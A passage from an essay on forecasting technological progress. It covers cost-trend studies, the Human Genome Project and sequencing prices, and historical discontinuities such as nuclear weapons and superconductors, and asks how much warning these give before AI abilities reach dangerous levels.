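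The central estimate turned out to be nearly right. Baumgärtner and Farmer give a typical module cost of $0.26 per watt for 2023, slightly less than a third of the 2013 figure.

Predicting when a technology will reach a given cost is not much easier if the technology is improving quickly. Farmer and Lafond found that volatility rises with the rate of improvement. By their fitted line, a technology whose cost falls at a rate of 0.5 a year has about four times the volatility of one whose cost falls at 0.1. Its cost also falls five times as fast, so for a forecast of the same length, the uncertainty about the date, in years, is about four-fifths as large.

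In this model, the rate of improvement does not depend on how near the target is. Solar modules, for example, do not improve faster because solar power is about to become cheaper than coal. If AI follows the same pattern, the last stretch before a danger level will take as long as any earlier stretch of equal size on the logarithmic scale.

Later checks mostly support the method. Baumgärtner and Farmer report that actual renewable costs have typically fallen within its 95% forecast intervals, although intervals this wide are a lenient test. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. The formulas came closer than the experts did, but every method underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies. Farmer and Lafond found the opposite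 tendency at long horizons. Their broader sample deserves more weight, because six technologies from one sector, checked in a single year, could easily all have progressed unusually fast by chance. Still, forecasts based on a well-tested trend can predict progress too late across a whole field at once.

### Performance instead of cost

Cost is an imperfect measure of what a technology can do. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, therefore studied measures of technical performance in 28 fields, including magnetic resonance imaging and electric motors. An exponential trend over time fitted the data well in all 28. The number of patents, which the researchers used as a measure of effort, fitted performance equally well in fewer than half. Performance improved exponentially even in fields where patenting did not grow exponentially,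 which suggests that time predicts performance better than effort does.

The pace of improvement varies enormously between fields. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) puts the range in this group of studies at 3.1% to 65% a year, with each field's rate roughly constant over time. Performance takes about 22 years to double at the slowest rate and little more than a year at the fastest, that of optical data transmission.

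*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) uses patent data to predict how fast 1,757 fields of technology improve. According to a summary by the think tank ITIF (2020), more than 60% of the fields are predicted to improve by less than 12.5% a year, and the 20 fastest all involve software. An earlier study by Benson and Magee, described in *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017), found a strong but imperfect link between patent data and measured rates (R² = 0.76). The ranking of fields is therefore more trustworthy than the predicted rate for any one of them.

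### Where the rate changes

The clearest evidence that progress has sped up comes from much longer records. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) examined data storage, data transmission and calculating speed, each in absolute terms and per dollar. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century. They fitted curves with a parameter, λ, that is zero for exponential growth and negative for faster-than-exponential growth. In all six series, λ was negative and statistically significant, so doubling times had shrunk.

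In *What Next?* (1999), the computer scientist Jim Gray reports that computing power per dollar doubled every 7 years before transistors, every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year after that. A thousandfold gain takes ten doublings, which is 70 years at the first pace, 23 at the second and 10 at the third. Someone who had extrapolated the trend of the 1940s would have expected cheap computing decades too late.

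The six series do not show what kind of acceleration took place, because two exponentials with one break between them fit about as well as a smoothly accelerating curve. The extrapolations differ greatly, and only some of them reach infinity at a finite date. Farmer and Lafond suggest one way to reconcile these results with their own, which is that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only over periods of about 50 years or less.

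Muehlhauser and Rieber's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* lists several slowdowns in other computing records. Processor clock speed stopped improving exponentially in 2004. For two decades, makers of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, quadrupled chip capacity every three years. After 1998 they only doubled it every two years, and the doubling that began in 2006 took four years. Hard drive prices fell for about 30 years, then stayed comparatively flat after floods in Thailand destroyed factories in 2011. Computations per dollar, however, were still growing exponentially when Muehlhauser and Rieber wrote. Blok, who kept tracking component prices until 2021 in *Trends in Computing (2011)*, describes a dramatic slowdown by then.

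Part of the difference is arithmetic. The long series from 2011 follow whichever machine held the record, from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. If each new kind of machine improves by a higher percentage each year than the one it replaces, the record speeds up with each replacement, even if each kind improves at a constant rate. When the parts of a total cost fall at different rates, the decline in the total slows, because the part that improves most slowly makes up a growing share of it. In wind power, for example, Baumgärtner and Farmer find that turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year, while the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen. They expect the cost of wind electricity to level off near $35 per megawatt-hour. In solar power, both kinds of cost have fallen at about the same rate, and they expect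 the decline to continue.

### How many speed up and how many slow down

| Records | Steady percentage rate | Speeding up | Slowing, or not improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer and Lafond, 66 cost series | 53, judged as a group | not counted separately | 13 without significant improvement |
| Magee and colleagues, 28 fields | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Nagy and colleagues (2011), 6 long computing and communication series | 0 | 6 | 0 |
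| Muehlhauser and Rieber, 5 computing series | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Baumgärtner and Farmer, solar and wind electricity | solar | neither | wind |

The rows overlap, so their numbers cannot be added up. DRAM, for example, is one of the 53 improving technologies in the first row and one of the four slowing ones in the fourth.

A single short series is also weak evidence that a technology improved at a steady rate. Styrene, a raw material for plastics, has 15 years of data, with an average decline of 7% a year and a volatility of 5%. With so few years and so much noise, the difference between the rates in the first and second halves of the record is uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way. The decline could therefore have sped up from 5% to 9% a year without being distinguishable from noise. Pooling many technologies, as Farmer and Lafond did, gives stronger evidence of steadiness, but it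 can hide a minority that accelerate.

On this evidence, premise 1 is wrong as a general rule if it means that technologies improve by a larger percentage each year as they mature. It is right for computing and communication over a century or more, and these are more similar to AI than styrene is.

### What the records allow anyone to infer about AI

The sample is biased towards success. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that the database draws on published studies of falling costs and is not a representative sample of products. A technology that never reached the market has no ten-year record of cost and production. Farmer and Lafond also left the 13 technologies that did not improve out of their forecasting test. Of the 53 series that remained, 39 are for chemicals or metals. The records therefore overstate how reliably technologies improve, and they probably omit projects that stalled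 just short of their goals.

Most of the series also have no defined point of completion. The chemical records end because a book went to press in 1972, not because a goal had been reached. These data therefore cannot show directly what share of a project's progress came near its completion, only whether the rate of progress was changing when the record stopped.

Cost records begin when somebody can already make the product, which is a more serious problem for the comparison with AI. Solar cells powered a satellite in 1958, and the records show how their price fell afterward. Worries about AI mostly concern the earlier step, from a system that cannot carry out a cyberattack to one that can. Cost curves are better evidence of how quickly an ability spreads once it exists, as falling prices let more people afford it.

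Within those limits, the records support a first guess that a graded measure of some AI ability will keep improving at the same percentage rate if that rate has been steady for several years, with errors that widen roughly as Farmer and Lafond's formula describes. Anyone who predicts a sudden acceleration just before the danger level needs a specific reason, such as a new method taking over or a surge in the kind of effort that drives progress under Wright's law. Predicting a slowdown also requires a specific reason. For example, an attack that requires several skills at once might advance only as fast as the slowest of them, much as wind power does.

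The pace of growth affects warning time at least as much as the shape of the curve. If the first credible sign in tests comes at half the danger level, exponential growth leaves one doubling time of warning. In most of the fields that Singh and colleagues rated, that would be more than five years. For transistors, whose cost fell at an exponential rate of 0.50 a year, it would be 17 months. A field that improves as fast as computer hardware has can therefore leave very little warning, even if its rate of improvement never rises.

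Older evidence from software comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), which looked at six areas of research on algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that programs follow. Better algorithms had contributed between 50% and 100% as much improvement as better hardware. Most of the gains were small, and together they formed a fairly smooth curve on a scale of years. That supports extrapolating from one year to the next, but such a curve can still contain a large step within a single year.

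## Genome sequencing as a test case

The Human Genome Project had a defined endpoint from the start, unlike most of the technologies in the cost records. In 1990 its planners set out to read the roughly 3 billion bases (the chemical letters of DNA) in the human genome within 15 years, and they declared the work complete in April 2003. Laboratories finished most of the sequence near the end of the project. The price of sequencing a genome, which people often confuse with the project's progress, followed a different pattern. It fell from $95 million in 2001 to $525 in 2022, and the fastest percentage declines came well before the end of that period.

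### How much of the genome was finished, and when

The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses the Human Genome Project to illustrate exponential growth. Fortune quotes him as saying that only 1% was done after seven years and that critics called the goal impossible. But a share that doubles every year grows from 1% to 100% in about seven years.

Checking this story requires a definition of "done". Laboratories called a stretch of DNA finished when it had no gaps and at most one error in 10,000 bases. By that standard, the totals were:

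| Date | Finished bases (millions) | Share of 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | no reliable count | probably under 1% |
| September 1998 | 190 | 6% |
| March 1999 | 260 | 9% |
| February 2000 | 535 | 18% |
| June 2000 | about 720 | 24% |
| February 2001 | about 1,000 | 33% |
| April 2003 | about 2,850 | 95% |

The 1998 figure comes from *Toward a Complete Human Genome Sequence* (1998), by the Sanger Centre and the Washington University Genome Sequencing Center, which together had done half of the work by then. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) gave the March 1999 total in *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion of Pilot Project*. The last figure is actually a count for May 2004 by Strategic Genomics (2006), a website that tracked the project for a bet on its completion date. The total grew by only 7 million bases over the next two years. Most of the missing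 sequence was in highly repetitive stretches that the project had left out of its goal because it could not read them with its methods.

None of these counts is from late 1997, the date in Kurzweil's story, but the later figures limit what the share could have been. Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, who led the project, recall in *The Human Genome Project* that attempts to more than double or triple output in a year nearly always failed. If laboratories had finished only 30 million bases (1%) by late 1997, they would have needed to finish another 160 million in the next eleven months, more than five times their total until then. If output at most tripled, they must already have finished at least about 48 million, or 1.6%. The true share was therefore probably closer to 2% than 1%.

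A looser measure gives a very different answer. In August 1997 the National Library of Medicine said that GenBank, the public database of DNA sequences, contained nearly 10% of the human genome. That figure must have included unfinished or duplicated pieces, since the finished share was only 6% a year later.

Kurzweil is right on the main point, that exponential growth predicted the project's completion far better than a straight line. In September 1998, a straight line through the project's first eight years would have put completion about 110 years away. Yearly doubling would have put it in August 2002, eight months too early. But the doubling was not steady. The amount of finished sequence doubled about every 11 months between September 1998 and June 2000, and about every 17 months from then until the end.

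Progress was heavily back-loaded on a linear scale, but it did not come late on a logarithmic scale. The last 22% of the project's time, after June 2000, brought three quarters of the finished sequence, which amounts to two doublings. If scientists knew between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the genome in 1990, the whole project took 10 to 13 doublings, so those two were only 15–20% of the total.

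### What the early years bought

Until 1996 the laboratories concentrated on maps, software and automation, according to Human Genome News' *Ramping Up for Production Sequencing* (1996), so the count of sequenced bases stayed near zero for years. Maps mattered because the machines could read only short fragments, which scientists then had to put in order. More than half of the human genome consists of repeated sequence, so fragments from different places can look alike. A map of known landmarks shows where each fragment belongs.

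The project's leaders set target dates for this groundwork. Collins and colleagues list a genetic map with 3,000 markers, achieved in September 1994, and a physical map with 52,000 landmarks, achieved in October 1998. In *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project*, Collins and Galas could reasonably describe the work as on track in 1993, even though laboratories had finished almost none of the sequence. A critic who measured progress by bases sequenced rather than milestones would have disagreed.

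Some insiders saw early on how the genome could be finished. In *The Common Thread*, Sulston (2002) recalls an e-mail from the geneticist Robert Waterston proposing that each of their laboratories speed up from at most ten million bases a year to 200 million. In 1995 the two laboratories proposed to sequence the whole genome by 2005 with existing technology, though to a slightly lower standard of accuracy than the project later adopted. They expected economies of scale and automation to bring the cost down. The following year, American funders began a $60 million trial at six centres. It was expected to sequence about 3% of human DNA in two years, according to Human Genome News' *NCHGR Initiates Sequencing Pilot Projects* (1996).

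### Why the end came so fast

The final rush was partly deliberate. In May 1998 the Perkin-Elmer Corporation, which made sequencing machines, and the geneticist Craig Venter set up Celera Genomics to sequence the genome privately. The public project's leaders feared that scientists would have to pay a subscription to see the result. At a meeting in Houston in February 1999, Collins proposed producing a rough "working draft" by the spring of 2000, 18 months ahead of the existing plan. This required a tenfold increase in output within months. The centres' directors doubted that it would work, but they agreed.

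The following month NHGRI awarded $81.6 million to three American centres, and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, made about $77 million available to the Sanger Centre. New sequencing machines arrived that year and at first performed poorly. By January 2000 the centres were reading 1,000 bases a second around the clock, compared with about 1,000 a day at the best-equipped laboratories in the mid-1980s.

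The public project and Celera both announced drafts in June 2000. The public laboratories had gone from 10% to 90% of the genome in 15 months, according to *The Human Genome Sequence Expedition*, so their draft doubled about every five months. They produced more than 60% of its sequence in the last six months, according to NHGRI's *International Human Genome Sequencing Consortium Announces "Working Draft" of Human Genome* (2000).

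Higher spending and better technology both contributed to the wider scale-up. In October 1998 the project could finish about 90 million bases a year at roughly 50 cents each. By November 2002 it could finish more than 1,400 million a year at less than 9 cents each. The lower cost per base accounts for a factor of five to six in that increase, and higher spending for nearly a factor of three.

Nobody could have predicted the Houston decision from a graph of past output. But the consortium announced its new timetable in March 1999, so anyone who followed the news had about 15 months' notice of the draft. If an AI company kept its plans private, people outside it would have less notice of a similar surge.

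### The price of a genome

NHGRI has tracked the cost of sequencing at the centres it funds since 2001. DNA sequencing is also one of the technologies in the cost records that Farmer and Lafond studied. NHGRI's estimates for a human-sized genome, rounded, include:

| Date | Cost per genome |
|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95 million |
| October 2004 | $18.5 million |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million |
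| October 2008 | $340,000 |
| October 2009 | $70,000 |
| October 2011 | $7,700 |
| October 2014 | $5,700 |
| October 2015 | $1,200 |
| May 2022 | $525 |

Up to October 2007, the cost of sequencing halved about every 20 months, slightly faster than the usual two-year doubling time of Moore's law. Over the next four years it halved about every five months. After October 2011 it halved only about every 33 months on average, with little change for three years and then a sharp drop in 2015. NHGRI's series ends in 2022. According to Front Line Genomics, the manufacturer Illumina claimed a price of $200 as of 2024, but that price may not cover the same costs as NHGRI's figures.

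The steep fall in cost began when the centres changed machines. The old machines used Sanger sequencing, which sorts DNA fragments by length and reads 500–600 bases from each. The new ones read far shorter fragments, often 75–150 bases, but read millions of them at the same time. Short fragments are harder to put together, so the machines have to read each part of the genome typically 30 times instead of 6.

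The change also altered what the series measures. According to NHGRI's *Cost Categories*, the figures from January 2008 onwards are for "re-sequencing", in which scientists line up DNA fragments against an existing human genome. This takes less reading than building a genome from scratch. The cheap genomes of 2008 therefore relied on the reference sequence that the Human Genome Project had finished in 2003. The series also leaves out the cost of developing the technology and most of the cost of analysing the results.

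How late the gains came depends on the scale even more than it did for the project:

| Measure | September 2001 to October 2007 | October 2007 to October 2011 | October 2011 to May 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the time | 29% | 19% | 51% |
| Share of dollars saved per genome | 92% | 8% | less than 0.01% |
| Share of the halvings in cost | 21% | 56% | 22% |
| Share of the gain in genomes per dollar | less than 0.01% | 7% | 93% |

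The middle row of gains is the most useful for forecasting because it shows when the percentage rate changed. Someone who extrapolated the trend in October 2007, after six years of fairly steady data with no sign of the coming speedup, would have expected a $7,700 genome in about 2023. It arrived in 2011, in a quarter of the expected time.

### Who could have foreseen the fall of 2008

Following the research gave people much more notice than following the price. In October 1998 the genome project's American leaders called for research into entirely new ways of sequencing, and thought that some far-sighted projects might need 5 to 10 years to produce results. They could not say which would succeed, and one candidate they mentioned, mass spectrometry, never became a practical way to sequence whole genomes.

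The signs became more specific in 2004, about four years before the fall in price, when NHGRI began funding new methods, aiming for a $100,000 genome in about five years and a $1,000 genome in about ten. Extrapolating the price trend at the time would have put the $100,000 genome in about 2014, but it arrived in 2009, in line with NHGRI's target. However, a funder's target is not a neutral forecast, and the $1,000 genome came about five years late by NHGRI's own figures.

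In 2005 the company 454 Life Sciences published a method that could read about 25 million bases in a four-hour run, roughly 100 times the output of existing machines, and began selling an instrument based on it. Any specialist could then see that the old trend might not last, two to three years before it broke.

The price series itself contained no advance sign of the sudden drop in January 2008. NHGRI's figures up to October 2007 cover only the old machines, even though laboratories could already buy the new ones. Part of the drop therefore reflects when the funded centres switched machines. A measure based on the best available machine would probably have started to fall earlier and fallen less abruptly.

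| What an observer followed | Approximate notice of the 2008 fall |
|---|---|
| Calls for research into new methods | 10 years, with no idea which method or exactly when |
| Funding programmes with price targets | 4 years |
| Published methods and machines on sale | 2 to 3 years |
| The official price series | none |

The earliest signs were the vaguest, so acting on them meant preparing for something that might not happen. By the time the evidence was strong, it was too late for an institution that needed five years to respond.

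### What institutions did with the time

The institutions that dealt with genetic discrimination began work long before the new sequencing machines existed. The Human Genome Project set aside 3–5% of its budget for research on ethical, legal and social questions. Collins and colleagues report that by April 2003 more than 40 US states had passed laws against genetic discrimination, many using model language that grew out of this research. The programme had also trained more than 3,000 judges in basic genetics.

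Federal law took longer. Members of Congress introduced the first bill in 1995, and President George W. Bush signed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act in May 2008. It bars employers and health insurers from discriminating based on genetic information but does not cover life insurance. Sequencing a genome still cost about $1 million that month, so the law came before most people could afford it.

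The response took about 13 years. If legislators had started only when the sequencing machines of 2005 appeared, and had worked at the same pace, they would have passed the law in 2018, when a genome cost little more than $1,000. They acted in time because the genome project had drawn attention to the problem, not because anyone had predicted the price.

They could also start early because they did not need to know how the future machines would work. A ban on firing people over their genes applies whether sequencing a genome costs $1 million or $500. Some AI safeguards, such as rules on reporting accidents, are similar. Others depend on the details of systems that do not exist yet, and the genome case is little help in judging how much of the work on those safeguards people can do in advance.

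Genome sequencing shows that several years of steady improvement do not guarantee that a trend will continue, and that a sharp break can come with warning. But it is famous partly because its price fell so dramatically, and technologies that never got past promising prototypes rarely become textbook examples. Estimating how often trends break, and how often anyone could have predicted the break, therefore requires a search across many technologies.

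## Sudden jumps in past technologies and whether they could be foreseen

AI Impacts has done the most thorough search for breaks like the one in sequencing costs. Its researchers spent several years looking for single advances that put a technology far ahead of its past trend, and they found ten that were both very large and clear. Nobody could have predicted any of the ten by extrapolating that trend. But people who followed a different trend, or who knew what engineers were building, had at least a year's notice of about six of them.

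### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

The researchers began with around ninety suggestions. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists their sources as questions posted on Facebook and Quora, private conversations, image searches for abrupt-looking graphs, and a public bounty. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reports that the bounty offered $50 to $500 for a strong example. For each suggestion they took up, the researchers chose something to measure, such as pounds of cotton cleaned per worker per day, and searched for historical data. They dropped many suggestions for lack of data and never finished investigating around fifty.

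They measured each jump in years of earlier progress:

size of jump = (new record − last record) ÷ past progress per year − years since the last record

Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been running at 2 units a year. A new record of 800 units represents 100 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the five years that have passed gives a jump of 95 years. Because the formula subtracts elapsed time, a technology can make no progress for a century, then make a century's progress overnight, and register no jump, even though people used to the lack of progress would be surprised.

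AI Impacts records every jump of at least ten years and calls a jump "large" if it is at least 100 years. It calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departed from it. With noisy or sparse data, a point can be far from the best-fitting line without being very surprising.

### What they found

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counts ten events that caused large, robust jumps:

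- the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt;
- the steamship Great Eastern;
- the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic (two events);
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War;
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight;
- the George Washington Bridge in New York;
- the first nuclear weapons;
- the first intercontinental missile;
- a ceramic superconductor.

Another five events caused robust jumps of 10 to 100 years, and 48 caused jumps that were less clear. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, gives a total of 88 jumps. This total is consistent with the number of events because one event can break several records. The 1919 flight, for example, set separate records for carrying passengers and weapons across the Atlantic. Grace's post gives the number of trends as 37 in its opening and 38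 in its summary, and the project's statistics use 38.

| | Jumps | Events that caused them | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 63 | 20 |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 29 | 15 |
| Robust | 20 | 15 | 16 |
| 100 years or more, and robust | 14 | 10 | 12 |

On average, a trend had a large, robust jump about once in a thousand years, but these jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress in the average trend.

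Sudden jumps also tend to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Grace found a sharp change in that rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, people who start preparing after a jump have less time than they would expect from the old trend, because progress after it will also be faster.

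### Aeroplanes and missiles: waiting for enough range

Ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until June 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland. They averaged 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equaled 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

Aeroplanes had gained their speed gradually. The Wright brothers' machine of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest liner averaged in 1909. Grace calculates that if it could have kept up that speed across the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and a non-stop crossing takes about 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes improved in both speed and range over the next sixteen years, but the extra speed did not affect the Atlantic record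 until their range reached 1,600 miles, when all of it counted at once.

This can happen whenever a technology has to pass a threshold on one quantity before its progress on another counts. The size of the jump depends on how far the newcomer is ahead when it qualifies:

size of jump ≈ (newcomer's speed on reaching the required range − old record) ÷ past yearly progress of the old record

Aeroplanes kept getting faster while they still lacked the range to cross the Atlantic, so the longer they took to reach that range, the larger the jump in crossing speed. The delay also gave observers more time to foresee the jump, because aeroplanes had been faster than ships over short distances for years. Observers could have estimated when aeroplanes would first cross by plotting their range, and how fast they would cross by plotting their speed. Newspaper readers also had some warning, since the Daily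 Mail offered a large prize in 1913 for the first crossing. An AI test that gives credit only for completed tasks has a similar threshold.

With missiles, physics forces the jump to be large. A ballistic missile has power only at the start of its flight and then coasts like a thrown ball, so its range depends on its launch speed. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the greatest range is:

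range = (launch speed)² ÷ g

To cover 1,600 miles, a missile must leave the ground at about 5 kilometres a second, which gives it a forward speed of about 7,000 knots. The fastest aeroplane to have crossed an ocean by 1945 averaged 288 knots, so the first missile to cross one had to break the record by a factor of more than twenty. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*, a missile slow enough to keep the jump under 100 years of progress at the earlier rate would have come down within 300 kilometres. The Soviet R-7, first tested successfully in August 1957, travelled at roughly 10,000 knots, a jump of about 500 years.

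People could have foreseen the jump in transatlantic speed years ahead from rocket records, but not from aircraft speeds alone. Germany's V-2 rocket reached a height of 175 kilometres in 1944. A rocket that can rise that far can travel about twice as far over the ground, or 350 kilometres, which is about a seventh of the shortest Atlantic crossing. Range grows with the square of speed, so rockets needed to become less than three times as fast to make the crossing. Anyone who had these figures in 1944 and expected rockets to keep improving could have predicted the jump and its approximate size 13 years in advance, though not its date.

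### Nuclear weapons

Over roughly a thousand years, explosives went from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and more than 3,000 years under other reasonable choices of trend.

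Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, attributes the size of the jump mostly to physics. Nuclear reactions typically release about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones. This difference alone would not rule out a gradual start. The first jet-powered cars, for instance, were only a little faster than the best piston-engined ones, and later ones pulled ahead.

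But a nuclear explosion needs a chain reaction, in which neutrons from each splitting atom split others. Below a certain amount of material, the critical mass, too many neutrons escape and the reaction dies out. Engineers therefore could not begin with a nuclear bomb slightly better than TNT and improve it year by year. The writer Gwern objected in a comment that weak nuclear weapons are possible, citing the American Davy Crockett, which had a yield of only about 10 tons of TNT. Another reader replied that the Davy Crockett was also small, so its power per kilogram was much closer to that of other nuclear weapons. Still, a critical mass limits the design less strictly than Grace first suggested.

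Money probably affected the date of the first atomic bombs more than the size of the jump in explosive power. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Grace thinks the first bombs would have been enormously powerful even if people had worked on them slowly for centuries.

The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and published their result the next month. Shortly before that, even physicists generally did not think a nuclear weapon was possible, according to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, but from about 1939 most considered it plausible. The first test was on 16 July 1945, so a physicist who read the journals had about six and a half years' notice that a bomb might be possible. That notice was vague, and Fermi's doubts in 1939 show that even leading specialists could discount it.

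People inside the Manhattan Project had more certain but shorter warning. Park (2023) writes in *How Have Nuclear Weapons Evolved Since Oppenheimer and the Trinity Test?* that the project took three years to develop the bomb and that only weeks separated the first test from the first use. The public learned of the weapon when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Newspaper readers might have heard of fission in 1939, but they had no warning that anyone was about to use it in a weapon.

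By one important measure, explosive power per dollar, nuclear weapons brought no jump. AI Impacts estimates that an early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, excluding development, while TNT cost about $10,500 a ton. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure leaves out the casing and other parts of a conventional bomb. A smooth trend is reassuring only if it measures what causes the harm, and an analyst who tracked explosive power per dollar would have noticed nothing unusual in the year when a single aircraft became able to destroy a city.

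### Warm superconductors

Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. The first, discovered in 1911, worked below 4.2 kelvin, or 4.2 degrees above absolute zero. Over the next 75 years the record temperature rose slowly but stayed below 30 kelvin. The leading theory, from 1957, seemed to rule out superconductivity at higher temperatures.

In 1986 the physicists Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found a ceramic that superconducts at 35 kelvin. The next year a related ceramic reached 93 kelvin. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* (2020) equates this second step to 140 years of progress at the previous rate of 0.41 kelvin a year. The new ceramic passed 77 kelvin, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, which was an important practical threshold because nitrogen is a cheap coolant. At the old rate, a forecaster in 1986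 would have expected superconductors to reach that threshold in about 2088.

Even specialists had at most about a year's notice, and the only sign was the 1986 superconducting ceramic. AI Impacts measures its advance as a jump of 26 years, but doesn't count it as robust because the earlier trend was uneven. The ceramic mattered because it was a new kind of material and because it broke a supposed limit. A respected theory had made the surprise worse by giving people a reason to expect progress to stop. Forecasters couldn't have plotted earlier progress in such ceramics, because there had been none. The record then kept rising at the faster pace of 5.7 kelvin a year and passed 130 kelvin by 1993.

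### The Great Eastern and the choice of curve

Isambard Kingdom Brunel's Great Eastern, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Estimates of how many years it was ahead of its time depend heavily on which curve the analyst fits to the earlier ships.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* has no complete record of large ships, so it uses the biggest British warships as a stand-in. If those warships grew exponentially, the Great Eastern, launched in 1858, was 416 years early by cargo capacity and 407 by weight. But the warships fit a hyperbola better. One divided by the cube of their capacity falls in roughly a straight line, which reaches zero in about 1869, when the curve implies infinitely large ships. On that curve a ship of any size is due by 1869, so the Great Eastern cannot be more than 11 years early. The equivalent figure by weight is 13 years.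 The capacity of the warships themselves made 11 jumps of ten years or more on the standard method and none on the hyperbola.

Both curves predicted later ship sizes poorly. One implied infinitely large ships in 1869, and the other implied that no ship would match the Great Eastern until the twenty-third century. A longer ship appeared in 1899, 41 years after the Great Eastern's launch. In a separate analysis, Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* puts the jump in length at about 40 years, which is closer to what happened than either curve's estimate.

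This case makes the general count less reliable, because AI Impacts assumes linear or exponential progress unless the data very clearly show otherwise. When a field's doubling time steadily shortens, that assumption can make predictable growth look like a series of jumps. All ten trends that AI Impacts treated as linear at some times and exponential at others contained jumps, compared with about half of the trends it treated as having one shape throughout.

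### How far to trust the count

AI Impacts found a large, robust jump in 32% of the trends it studied, but it studied those trends because somebody thought they contained jumps. It therefore offers the figure only as a loose upper limit for similar technologies. The researchers examined some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside those periods, which would partly offset the bias.

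Another problem is that nobody was trying to improve many of the things measured. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles up, when the previous record was about one mile, but the Germans wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away. AI Impacts sorted its trends by how closely they matched the purpose of the activity. Of the 88 jumps, 73 were in "product features", such as the size of a ship, which are useful but not the main point. The six trends that came close to measuring what a product was for had only two jumps, neither large.

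If people search hard for improvements, they probably find the small ones as they go and leave fewer big ones for later. This suggests the general usefulness of AI models should advance fairly smoothly, because companies compete to increase it. Developers do not generally set out to make models good at designing weapons, so that ability may be more likely to jump suddenly, as the height of the Paris Gun's shells did. Hacking is a mixed case because it draws on programming skills that developers work hard to improve.

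Grace acknowledges that robustness is also a personal judgement. She expected that further checking might change one or two entries on the list of ten, but would be surprised if it added or removed more than three. The standard can also exclude real jumps. Book production grew much faster after the printing press arrived, but the data points are 50 or 100 years apart, too sparse for a researcher to call any jump clear.

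### Sempere's survey of 50 technologies

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors had no interest in jumps. He read about each one and made a quick judgement. He thought 19 of the technologies had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He rated 12 of the jumps, or 24% of the sample, as "big", including those in radar, aluminium and printing. The full table is in a comment under *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a debate among AI researchers.

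These ratings use a looser standard than AI Impacts does. AI Impacts had already studied seven of the 12 technologies that Sempere rated big, and had found large, robust jumps in three. If the same proportion held for all 12, about five of the 50 technologies, or 10%, would meet its standard. Sempere reached a similar figure by assuming that closer study would confirm a third of his big jumps. The true rate for an ordinary technology is probably nearer to 10% than to AI Impacts' 32%, although seven cases are a small basis for this correction.

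Readers disputed several entries. Sempere based the transistor's rating on the MOSFET, the type that made modern chips possible. One reader pointed out that computing power per dollar improved at almost the same rate before and after the MOSFET's invention in 1959.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah accepted 24% as a reasonable chance of a big jump at some point in a field's history. But he thought a jump just as AI reaches roughly human-level intelligence was far less likely, leaving aside the possibility that his whole way of thinking about the question was wrong. One reason is that the jump would have to fall within a short part of the field's history. If a field lasts a century and a jump is equally likely at any time, a 24% chance over the century becomes less than 1% for a particular three-year stretch. Shah also argued that researchers have worked on AI for decades and so have already found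 many of the easy gains, and that nobody can point to anything in AI comparable to the new physics behind the atomic bomb.

The point about timing is strong, but it applies to one danger level at a time. If ten abilities are dangerous, each at its own level, an untimely jump could occur in any of ten stretches.

### Jumps in a fast-moving field

The investigation covered two AI trends: the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, and the error rate in an image-labelling contest, which the neural network AlexNet won by a wide margin in 2012. It found no jump of ten years or more in either. But ten years is a very high threshold in AI. If an ability doubles every four months, ten years of progress multiplies it by about a billion, so no plausible advance would qualify. Chess programs were four years ahead of their trend in 2008, and a lead of that size would eliminate any warning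 shorter than four years.

To see what the historical jumps would mean in a fast field, it is better to compare how many times over each one multiplied the previous record:

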